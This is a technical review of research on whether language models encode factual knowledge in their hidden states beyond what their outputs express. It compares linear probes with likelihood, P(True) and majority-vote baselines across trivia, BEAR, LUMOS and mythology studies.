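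With a realistic number of candidate answers, a wrong label that flips K* may barely change K. Suppose a question has 220 candidates and a score ranks the three correct ones in the top three places. If the judge wrongly rejects the top answer, the other two correct answers each rank below one of the 218 answers labelled incorrect. K falls from 1 to 434/436, or about 0.995, while K* falls from 1 to 0.

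Wrongly accepting an answer can lower K more. Suppose only one of the 220 candidates is correct, the score ranks it first, and the judge also accepts a wrong answer from the middle of the list. That answer ranks below 109 of the 218 remaining wrong ones, so K drops from 1 to 327/436, or 0.75. All the mistakes in the hand-checked sample were wrongly accepted answers. If each of the estimated 130 wrongly accepted spouse answers fell in a different question, they would affect about 9% of the spouse questions. K probably drops less than in the example above, because a wrongly accepted answer often resembles the right one, and a good score would then rank it fairly high too.

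The hand check tested only whether the judge had matched each candidate to the gold answer correctly, so it also leaves out errors in the gold answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts for a sample of answers from EVOUNA, a collection of systems' answers to general trivia questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually correct. LLM judges that saw only the reference answers tended to repeat such mistakes, and judges with access to retrieved facts did better. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that strict comparison with a reference mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. Across 900 human-labelled examples, automatic methods, including seven LLM judges, agreed with a human annotator much less than two humans agreed with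 each other.

The error rate should be far lower for the four relations, because Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with one clear answer and most of the 200 or so candidates per question are clearly wrong. But Wikidata may list only one spouse for someone who has married twice. The other spouse's name would then count as wrong, which would lower K for any score that ranked it high.

### Fixed lists of wrong answers

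Some benchmarks supply the wrong answers, so researchers don't need to sample answers from the model or judge them. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) has 7,731 items covering 60 relations. Each item has a fixed list of options. Each option goes into the same sentence, for example "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". The model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. Most relations have between 5 and 25 options, with an average of about 23. Relations in which every subject has its own answer, such as country and capital, have 60. Random guessing would score 4.7%, and the best model in the study, Llama 2 13B, scored 66.9%.

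BEAR can use guessable relations like capitals because it balances the answers. Within a relation, each option is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by preferring common answers. In LAMA, an earlier benchmark without this balancing, "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch for a question about its manufacturer. They used approximate matching, which would probably have excluded the Volvo B58 too.

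A fixed list also costs less, and it makes models easier to compare because they all get the same candidates. The money saved can go towards more phrasings. BEAR has three templates per relation. For most models, the overall score varied by only about a percentage point between templates, but individual relations could be much less stable. On one relation about capitals, the accuracy of BERT, an older Google model, fell by roughly 80% when the wording changed, while Llama 2 models showed no such drop. The study by Gekhman and colleagues has only four relations and one template for each, so an awkward template could affect a quarter of the questions.

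The main drawback is that the wrong answers no longer come from the model. A list of manufacturers might include BMW by chance, but not because Gemma confuses a bus with an engine. Each option also appears under only one name, so the test can't show whether a model recognises both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses". A model can also pass even if it is unlikely to produce the answer unprompted.

The number of candidate answers also affects the results. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) varied the number of options in BEAR's 60-option relations and found that accuracy and confidence both fell as options were added. Calibration error, the mismatch between the two, stabilised only after 15 to 20 options. K is less sensitive to the number of candidates because it is a share of pairs, so removing wrong candidates at random doesn't change its expected value, although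 it does make K* easier to achieve.

Supplied answer options can also contain clues to which one is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, including many wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, where guessing would give 10%. The machine-written wrong answers apparently made the correct ones easier to spot.

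BEAR's balanced lists largely prevent this, since the options alone give no hint of which one is right for a given subject. Gekhman and colleagues' candidate lists lack that protection, because for 56% of their questions the only correct candidate comes from Wikidata and every wrong one comes from the model. If Wikidata's names tend to be more complete or more formal, a probe could score them higher without using any information about the fact in question.

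## Scoring each answer from the outputs and from the hidden states

Once the candidates have labels, Gekhman and colleagues give each one four scores. Three use only the model's output probabilities and involve no training. The fourth comes from the probe, so it also depends on the training examples and the choice of layer.

### Producing an answer

For an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the formula for answer likelihood is

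P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Gekhman and colleagues compute the probability of a candidate answer without having the model generate it. They write out the question with the candidate as the model's reply, including the formatting markers around a reply. They then run the model over this text once and read off the probability of each answer token. This lets them score a gold answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

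The length-normalised version reduces the penalty on long answers:

P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) × Σ log P(aᵢ|q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)]

Length normalisation can overcorrect, because the rest of a name is often nearly certain after its first token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a four-token name has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and that a one-token rival has a probability of 0.25. The model is about 26 times as likely to produce the rival, but the long name gets the higher normalised score, 0.31 against 0.25, because its three near-certain tokens raise its average. In tests on TriviaQA by Orgad and colleagues, the score of an answer's least likely token separated right answers from wrong ones better than the average over all tokens, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.60 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 against 0.66 for Llama 3 8B.

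Both likelihood scores depend on wording as well as correctness, because the probability of a correct answer is split among its possible phrasings. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested perplexity, which carries the same information as P_norm, on a free-form version of the MMLU exam questions. It generally didn't predict whether an answer was right, and it didn't become more useful in stronger models. These tests compared answers to different questions, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking answers to the same question.

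### Checking an answer

P(True) measures whether the model accepts a proposed answer. The prompt asks for the letter A if the candidate is correct or B if it is incorrect. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Gekhman and colleagues use only the logits of the two letters, z_A and z_B:

P(True) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

The model judges every candidate with a single token, so a candidate's length and number of alternative wordings no longer directly lower its score. A general tendency to reply "correct" doesn't affect K, because adding the same amount to z_A for every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged.

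A bias towards certain candidates matters. Kadavath and colleagues report that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, and that models of every size could classify samples from smaller models more easily. This could lower K for P(True), because nearly all the wrong candidates are the model's own samples and the correct one often isn't. The probe ranks the same candidates, but it is trained partly on wrong answers that the model generated.

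P(True) can also produce ties. These models often run in a 16-bit number format in which values between 0.5 and 1 come in steps of 1/256, or about 0.004. The P(True) values above 0.9 in the Volvo example (0.980, 0.941 and 0.926) all match multiples of 1/256 to three decimals. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" may therefore be due only to rounding.

Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, either as a probability or as a score on scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. They dropped these verbal scores after poor results in early experiments, and note that such scores have mainly been effective on reasoning tasks. Coarse scales also produce many ties, which lower K. Kapoor and colleagues found verbal confidence relatively good at separating right answers from wrong ones, though poorly calibrated. They tested only one answer per question, so there were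 no ties between candidates for the same question.

### From hidden state to score

The internal score takes five steps:

1. Write out the question and the candidate as if the model had received the question and replied with the candidate. This is the same kind of text as for answer likelihood.
2. Run the model over the text and record the hidden state of the question-answer pair at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression to training answers labelled right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). With s = σ(θ·h + b), the fitting procedure looks for the θ and b that minimise the average of −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s).
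4. Test each layer's probe on a development set, which has 189 to 198 questions depending on the model, and keep the best layer.
5. Use that probe's output s as the score of each test candidate.

*LUMOS* (2026), which uses almost the same method, takes the hidden state at the last token. The choice of token can matter a lot in long replies. Orgad and colleagues compared the end of the reply with the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Using the answer token raised the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. Gekhman and colleagues told the models to reply with only the name, so the two positions are close together.

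The best layer varies with the model and the type of statement. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, an earlier version of their paper on hidden states and multiple-choice questions, found it between 56% and 70% of the way through five models. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiments of Azaria and Mitchell. Middle layers again worked best on statements built from templates, but the last few layers worked best on sentences that the OPT model had written. When researchers choose the best of several dozen layers using fewer than 200 questions, their choice depends partly on luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the test questions, so it can lead them to pick a worse layer but shouldn't inflate K.

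Because σ always increases and b is the same for every candidate, the probe ranks a right answer a above a wrong answer c exactly when

θ·(h(q, a) − h(q, c)) > 0

Anything the question contributes equally to both hidden states cancels out. Only the difference between the two answers affects K.

The examples determine which difference the probe learns. Instead of fitting a probe, Armstrong and colleagues found a direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 questions. A logistic regression trained on the same examples came within 2.1 points of this method's accuracy. They also tried a direction from the average difference between a right answer and no answer. With this second direction, Gemma 2 2B picked the right option on four-option science questions only 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the right-minus-wrong direction. The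 second direction had mostly captured whether an answer was present.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, 500 from each relation, with one right and one wrong answer per question. A probe trained on half as many questions performed almost as well, which they take as evidence that theirs had enough data. High accuracy on the training answers would be weak evidence that the probe works, because a hidden state of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit 2,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. They also tried a separate probe for each relation, but kept the single probe because the conclusions were similar.

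### Keeping test facts out of training

Gekhman and colleagues used a separate part of EntityQuestions, filtered the marriage questions, and removed every training question that also appears in the test set.

These steps keep the tested facts out of training, but the same name can still be the right answer to both a training question and a test question, because one record label represents many artists and one company makes many products. A probe could learn to give high scores to names that are often right, which would raise K without reflecting any knowledge of the particular artist or product. The effect is probably small for spouses, because few people are the answer to more than one marriage question. Researchers could measure it by computing K separately for test questions whose answers never occur in training.

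### Which answers the probe should learn from

Gekhman and colleagues classify training examples by whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the candidate is right:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is right | Known and right | Unknown and right |
| The candidate is wrong | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

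The probe is meant to learn the difference between right and wrong answers to questions the model knows the answer to. If the model doesn't know the answer, its hidden states may contain nothing that corresponds to the label.

One common method of training a probe pairs the gold answer with a made-up wrong one. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, changed hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34. A language model usually gives such replacements a low probability, so the probe may learn to recognise improbable text.

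Servedio and colleagues tested this with false statements that the model finds about as probable as the true ones (perplexity at most 10% higher). For Llama 2 7B, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. Training on the more plausible statements raised it only to 77%, and at other layers it didn't help, perhaps because this training set was much smaller. The less plausible false statements had clearly made the original test easier, but there is little sign that they had taught the classifier only to measure probability.

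Probes trained on supplied answers can also fail on answers a model writes itself. *Circe* (2026) tested a probe trained on the labelled answers of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On responses from Llama 3 8B, this probe and another supervised method had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 across four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA itself.

Another common method is to have the model answer each question and then label the answers as right or wrong. Models are usually right when they know the answer and wrong when they don't, so the probe can do well by detecting whether the question is familiar.

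There is good evidence that familiarity is easy to detect. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict from the question alone whether it could answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues probed the last token of the question, before the model answered, and got 0.76 for Mistral 7B and 0.77 for Llama 3 8B. Their best probes, which read the answer token, reached 0.85 and 0.83. Much of the answer-token probes' performance could therefore come from the question.

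Kapoor and colleagues separated the influence of the question from that of the answer. They fine-tuned a model to predict whether its answers were right, but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original labels. The model could then learn only which questions it tends to get right. It predicted correctness about as well as an ordinary probe, but much worse than a model fine-tuned on the real answers.

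Servedio and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on TriviaQA questions for which roughly half of a model's ten sampled answers were right, so familiarity couldn't help. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 56% to 59%, depending on the layer. This is a hard test because the model may have only a weak grasp of such questions, but it suggests that results on ordinary generated answers overstate how well a probe can compare two answers to the same question.

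*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides a model's errors by how much the answer depended on the subject of the question. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. In 7,381 of the errors, the answer depended little on the subject, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone it has no information about. The other 1,406 errors depended strongly on the subject, as in the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for many years. Existing detectors caught the guesses with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like the Chicago one. A model can associate a subject with a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so these errors correspond only roughly to "known and wrong", but they show how rare and how hard to detect such examples can be in ordinary training data.

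### Training on known questions

Gekhman and colleagues therefore assume that a model probably knows an answer if it gives that answer under greedy decoding. They keep only training questions whose greedy answer exactly matches the gold answer, and use that answer as the right example. They then sample 200 more answers at temperature 2, have the judge label them, and pick one wrong answer at random. If none are wrong, they discard the question.

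The high temperature makes errors more common. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, temperature 2 changes these to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The chance of sampling a token other than the most likely one rises from 10% to about 30%.

This design protects against the familiarity shortcut because every training question has one right and one wrong answer, so a probe that used only the question would be right half the time. Pairing alone achieves this, and *LUMOS* also pairs its answers this way. Restricting the training set to known questions is instead meant to make the labels match something the model has stored.

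It is harder to rule out that the probe learned to measure likelihood instead of correctness. In each training pair, the right answer is always the greedy one, which usually has a high probability, while the wrong one is a random sample from a flattened distribution. A probe that measured only likelihood would therefore classify most of the training pairs correctly. However, it would also rank test candidates much as answer likelihood does, and the actual probe doesn't. In the Volvo example, its top-ranked answer is one that the model practically never produces. If the probe relies partly on likelihood, its K is probably lower as a result.

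Exact matching could make the probe favour Wikidata's style of naming, because every right training answer is worded essentially as in Wikidata, while the wrong answers are in the model's own wording. This preference would help the probe with the gold answers added to the test candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues say they didn't test whether the risks of the two common methods occur in their own setup, and argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion. Their argument holds for flaws that weaken the probe, but not for a shortcut that improves its ranking. Researchers could measure how much the choice of training examples matters by training separate probes on made-up negatives, ordinary generated answers and known questions, then comparing K on the same test candidates.

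### The probe has labels and P(True) has none

The probe learned from 4,000 labelled answers, while P(True) used no labelled examples. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, pointed out the same imbalance in earlier comparisons. They tested GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on three sets of questions and factual claims. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, a probe was 63.5% accurate and the model's own outputs were 51.1% accurate. After they fine-tuned the model on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs were more accurate than the original model's probe by 4.0% on CREAK and by 6.9% on a set of science questions, but the probe remained 1.7% ahead on the third set.

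Kapoor and colleagues came closer to an equal comparison by training several methods on the same set of about 20,000 graded answers. One method trained a small neural network to read the unchanged model's last hidden state. Another fine-tuned the model to reply "i" or "ii" to say whether an answer was correct. The fine-tuned model predicted correctness better than the small network, especially on free-form questions, and fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained baselines. However, the small network was at a disadvantage because it read only the last layer.

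Neither experiment is conclusive. Fine-tuning changes the model, so better outputs afterwards don't show that the original model's outputs already contained the information. Using labels for the probe is also reasonable, because the training set excludes the tested facts. The probe can't learn from the labels who makes the Volvo B58, only how to read the hidden states or which superficial features tend to go with right answers.

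Recalibrating P(True) with labels wouldn't change K, because adjusting its threshold or temperature leaves the candidates in the same order. Villuri and colleagues traced the wrong verdicts in their reasoning tests mainly to a misplaced threshold, an error that doesn't affect K. Labels can also be used for worked examples in the prompt, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* gives P(True) six. But Kadavath and colleagues found that extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they may not close much of a gap in K.

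A matched comparison would train a small classifier on output probabilities alone, using the same 4,000 answers as the probe. Its inputs could include answer likelihood, the length-normalised score and P(True) under several prompts. Researchers would choose these prompts on the same development set they use to choose the probe's layer. The classifier's output would still be an external score under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, which restricts the information a score may use but allows trained parameters.

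Researchers could also change one feature of P(True) at a time. In models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rescaled last hidden state, h. P(True) is therefore σ((w_A − w_B)·h), where w_A and w_B are the weights for the two letters. This has the same form as a linear probe, but the weights come from the model's own training.

| Score | Prompt | Layer | Labelled answers |
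|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Check the answer | Last | 0 |
| Probe on the last layer | Check the answer | Last | 4,000 |
| Probe on the best layer | Check the answer | Best on the development set | 4,000 |
| Probe used in the study | Answer the question | Best on the development set | 4,000 |

Comparing the first row with the second would show the effect of the labels, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of using an earlier layer. Gekhman and colleagues found in early experiments that the choice of prompt made little difference to the probe, so the last step is probably small.

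A probe trained on correctness labels may also learn a skill that has little to do with the model under test. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. A useful control would therefore be to train the same kind of probe on a second model's hidden states as it reads the same candidate answers. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the first probe's success would be weaker evidence about what the first model knows, although the second model might know the same facts.

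## Results on trivia questions and at other model sizes

Gekhman and colleagues report an average relative gap of 40%, based on four relations and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Studies of trivia questions mostly use a simpler measure than K. They sample several answers to each question, use a probe to choose one, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of choosing by the outputs alone.

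This measure gives credit only for ranking a right answer first. It also covers only answers the model produced, so an answer like "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 samples, can't raise the probe's score.

### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question at temperature 1 from four models. Their probe, trained to detect errors in greedy answers, read the last token of the answer itself. They compared the sampled answer with the highest probe score to the greedy answer, a randomly chosen sample, and the most frequent sample (a majority vote).

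| Model | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe | Probe minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% | −3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% | +2 |

The best external method here is the majority vote, which uses only the model's outputs. On average, the probe beat it by less than one point. The probe did better with the two instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests, but lost to the majority vote with the original Mistral.

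These averages hide large differences between questions. Orgad and colleagues grouped the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct were:

| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in at least half, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
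| More than ten different answers, at least one right | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| The same wrong answer in at least half, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |

The majority vote's 99% and 0% follow almost directly from how the groups are defined, so random choice is a better baseline within each group. In the last group, 15% of the sampled answers were right, but the probe chose a right one for 53% of the questions. One of these questions asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe chose "Blaenavon", which is correct.

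The other models showed the same pattern, but less strongly. In the last group, choosing answers with the probe instead of at random raised accuracy from 22% to 43% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 18% to 35% for the original Llama, and from 20% to 27% for the original Mistral.

The probe therefore captures some information that answer frequency doesn't. But on questions that Mistral 7B Instruct mostly answered correctly, the probe replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one about one time in ten. A user can't avoid this by applying the probe only where the model is mostly wrong, because they can't tell from 29 identical answers whether those answers are right. Combining the probe's score with answer frequency might work better than using either alone.

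The probe's advantage over the majority vote ranged from 0 to 21 points on arithmetic word problems and a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns.

### A similar test with reasoning models

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found even less advantage when they tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled 32 answers per question at temperature 0.6 and used a linear probe to score each one from the hidden state just before the final answer.

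On TriviaQA, the probe chose correctly 77.8% of the time for Qwen and 71.7% for Ministral, compared with 77.1% and 72.8% for the majority vote. Results were just as close on EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, where the probe scored 31.5% for Qwen and 23.1% for Ministral, compared with 30.6% and 23.7% for the majority vote. Across both models and four datasets, the probe ranged from 3.4 percentage points below the majority vote to 0.9 above it.

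For 87.9% of the TriviaQA questions, at least one of Qwen's 32 answers was right, about ten points above what either method achieved. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, so the difference may not all reflect knowledge. The probe's accuracy on these questions stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain its weakness.

The probe was much better at identifying which questions a model could answer than at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, its pooled AUROC for Qwen was 0.948. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than answer frequency.

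The training data may explain part of this. Xi and colleagues trained the probe on about 10,000 answers, roughly one per question, and Orgad and colleagues also trained on one greedy answer per question. Gekhman and colleagues used paired answers to rule out the familiarity shortcut, but neither trivia experiment did. A better-trained probe might therefore do better on trivia, and repeating both experiments with paired training answers would show how much better.

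Written reasoning may also leave less hidden knowledge for a probe to find. In a separate analysis of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Xi and colleagues searched Qwen's reasoning for the right answer. It appeared in 76.4% of attempts, and the final answer was right in 89.1% of those. These figures imply that about three in ten wrong final answers followed reasoning that had mentioned the right one. In such cases the model failed to choose the right answer, but the answer wasn't hidden, because anyone could read it in the reasoning.

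### Filtering answers without an output baseline

A probe can also filter answers instead of choosing one per question. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. They had trained their linear probe on simple true and false statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements, so it couldn't have learned what correct trivia answers tend to look like. The probe accepted an answer if it estimated a probability above 0.5 that the answer was true.

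Overall, 55.29% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were right. For every 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 514 | 289 | 803 |
| Rejected | 39 | 158 | 197 |

The probe accepted 803 answers, including 93% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 55% among all answers to 64% among those accepted. That increase is substantial, since only 553 answers were right and even a perfect filter that accepted 803 would have reached only 69%.

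This result isn't an estimate of hidden knowledge, because Bao and colleagues report no matching result for an output score. A matched test would accept the 803 answers with the highest likelihood, or the highest P(True). If 64% of those were also right, the probe would have added nothing. Their test also pools answers to different questions, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting answers to unfamiliar questions.

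### Model size in one family with public training data

Larger models answer more questions correctly, which could mean that they store more facts, express more of what they store, or both. *LUMOS* tries to separate these explanations using the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2-Instruct, whose training data are public. Another model wrote four-option questions from web pages and academic papers in the training data. For facts the models couldn't have seen, the researchers used questions about events after the OLMo 2 release cutoff.

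*LUMOS* concludes that the models encode facts they don't express, that this gap narrows at 13 billion parameters and reverses at 32 billion, and that it exists only for facts seen in training. The argument relies on ranks. The researchers measured output accuracy and a probe score under 48 conditions, which combined three model sizes, four question sets and four ways of prompting. They then ranked the conditions from best to worst, separately for each measure.

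For the 7B model on web questions, with no examples in the prompt, output accuracy ranked 23rd and the probe score ranked 5th. The probe score was therefore high compared with probe scores in other conditions, but this doesn't show that the probe got more questions right than the model did. The probe score is the average score the probe gave to right answers, not an accuracy, so a probe that gave 0.8 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score high. The same problem affects the paper's most prominent comparison, 84% internally against 54% in the outputs for rare facts.

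On web questions, the probe score ranked 18 places ahead of accuracy at 7B and 13 places ahead at 13B, but 10 places behind at 32B. On academic questions, it was 7 places ahead at 7B and 10 behind at 13B. Some reversal was almost inevitable, because both measures are ranked over roughly the same 48 places, so a lead in some conditions has to be balanced by a deficit in others. The deficits fell on the largest model because accuracy rose with size and the probe score mostly didn't. The ranks don't support the idea that the probe score leads only on seen facts either, since at 7B it was also 14 and 17 places ahead on the two sets of unseen questions.

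A better comparison is available in the same paper. The researchers adapted Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to score all four options from the hidden states and choose the highest. Its accuracy can be set directly against the model's own, since guessing gives 25% in both cases. Each cell gives the model's accuracy first and the classifier's second:

| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
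| Seen, web | 70.1% / 83.2% | 74.3% / 84.4% | 80.2% / 86.2% |
| Seen, academic | 75.5% / 75.7% | 79.8% / 83.0% | 83.0% / 82.6% |
| Unseen, news quiz | 24.6% / 37.6% | 32.0% / 43.4% | 41.8% / 45.6% |
| Unseen, current events | 47.5% / 67.1% | 52.6% / 74.8% | 60.5% / 75.0% |

On the web questions, the classifier's lead fell from 13 points to 10 and then 6 as model size increased. On the academic questions, there was little difference at any size. The lead was largest for entities that appeared only once in the training data, where it fell from 22 points at 7B to 17 and then 11. For common entities, it was never more than about 4 points. A simple explanation would be that models store rare facts weakly and larger models are better at stating them.

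However, the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at temperature 1, while the classifier always gives its top choice. Using the model's most frequent answer would probably raise its accuracy, and more so for the small model, whose answers varied more. On the web questions, 83% of the 7B model's answers matched its most frequent choice, compared with 90% for the 32B model, so the gain could be at most 17 points for the small model and 10 for the large one. The actual gain is probably much smaller, but it would shrink with model size, as the measured gap does. Using the probabilities of the lettered options, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

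The unseen questions raise a more serious doubt. The classifier's lead on current events was 20, 22 and 14 points, larger at every size than its lead on web questions. These models can't have stored news from after their release, although earlier knowledge may help with some of the questions. Much of the lead probably comes from something else, such as how plausible an option sounds or how it is worded, and the same clues could help on the seen questions. (The main analysis in *LUMOS* leaves out unseen questions that any of the models had answered correctly without options. The lead on current events is still 12 to 20 points there, while on the news quiz it disappears or reverses.)

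Villuri and colleagues also found a smaller gap in larger models, using a better-matched output score but reasoning tests that don't involve recall. The probe's lead over the models' raw "yes" and "no" scores fell from 0.076 AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion.

### Gods and heroes in 18 models

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tests knowledge of mythology in many more models and reports a much larger gap. It covers 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers listed who fills each of 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures, including Greek, Finnish and Chinese, for a total of 270 names.

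A linear probe used the hidden states for a sentence such as "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god" to predict which of the ten cultures the name belonged to. At the best layer, it was right 79% of the time on average. The researchers also asked each model for the name, with questions such as "In Norse mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" The models were right 26% of the time. The gap averaged 53 points, ranging from 26 for Gemma 4 31B to 70 for Llama 3.2 1B.

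The probe and the model do different tasks. The probe has to identify the culture from the name, while the model has to produce the name from the culture. A person may recognise that a name sounds Finnish without being able to name a single Finnish god. Spelling alone helps a lot with the probe's task, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 60%. The listed answer to the Norse question is also "Thor", so a model that answers "Odin" gets no credit, even though the study notes that Odin is the chief sky god.

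Chelombitko and colleagues ran a fairer control in which the model chose among ten names for the same role, one from each culture. Like the probe's task, this requires matching names to cultures, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time on both. The models averaged 67%. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each of five families.

| Family and sizes | Probe | Choosing the name | Producing the name |
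|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2B to 8B | 79% → 88% | 20% → 74% | 9% → 25% |
| Phi 4, 3.8B to 14B | 83% → 86% | 52% → 86% | 20% → 31% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 75% → 80% | 40% → 67% | 12% → 24% |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 77% → 83% | 42% → 83% | 13% → 26% |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 61% → 69% | 41% → 95% | 27% → 43% |

When models have to produce the name, the gap shrinks by only 7 or 8 points in each family. Elsewhere the paper reports 36% instead of 43% for Gemma 4 31B, which would leave Gemma's gap almost unchanged. When models have to choose the name, the gap disappears in the largest Phi and Yi models and reverses in the largest Gemma. Seven of the 18 models chose the name at least as accurately as the probe identified the culture. The smallest Llama's score of 20% is a poor measure of its knowledge because the model rarely followed the required answer format.

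Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs when the model generates a name. The difference between 67% for choosing a name and 26% for generating one supports this. But choosing a name is also an output test, which the researchers scored from the probabilities of the lettered options. So 41 of the 53 points are a gap between two external measures. Only the remaining 12 could be hidden knowledge, and they come mainly from the smaller models.

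### Which results can be compared

| Study | Models | Candidates per question | Internal score | External score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Distinct answers from about 1,000 samples, plus the gold answer | K of a probe | Highest K of three output scores | 40% relative, on average |
| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B; Llama 3 8B | 30 samples | 62%; 68% | Majority vote: 65%; 68% | −3; 0 points |
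| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B Instruct; Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30 samples | 71%; 73% | Majority vote: 67%; 71% | +4; +2 points |
| Xi and colleagues, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B; Ministral-3-8B | 32 samples | 77.8%; 71.7% | Majority vote: 77.1%; 72.8% | +0.7; −1.1 points |
| Xi and colleagues, EntityQuestions | Qwen3-14B; Ministral-3-8B | 32 samples | 31.5%; 23.1% | Majority vote: 30.6%; 23.7% | +0.9; −0.6 points |
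| Bao and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 samples | 64.1% of accepted answers right | No matched score | Not measured |
| *LUMOS*, seen web questions | OLMo 2 7B; 13B; 32B | 4 options | 83.2%; 84.4%; 86.2% | Average of 11 answers: 70.1%; 74.3%; 80.2% | +13; +10; +6 points |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | 18 models, 1.2B to 34B | 10 cultures or names | 79% | Choosing: 67% | +12 points |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | 18 models, 1.2B to 34B | 10 cultures for the probe, none for the model | 79% | Producing: 26% | +53 points |

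The TriviaQA results of Orgad and colleagues and Xi and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because both measure a probe's choice against a majority vote over about 30 samples. Their gaps range from −3 to +4 points. The two studies used different temperatures, token positions and types of model, so the small differences between their results mean little.

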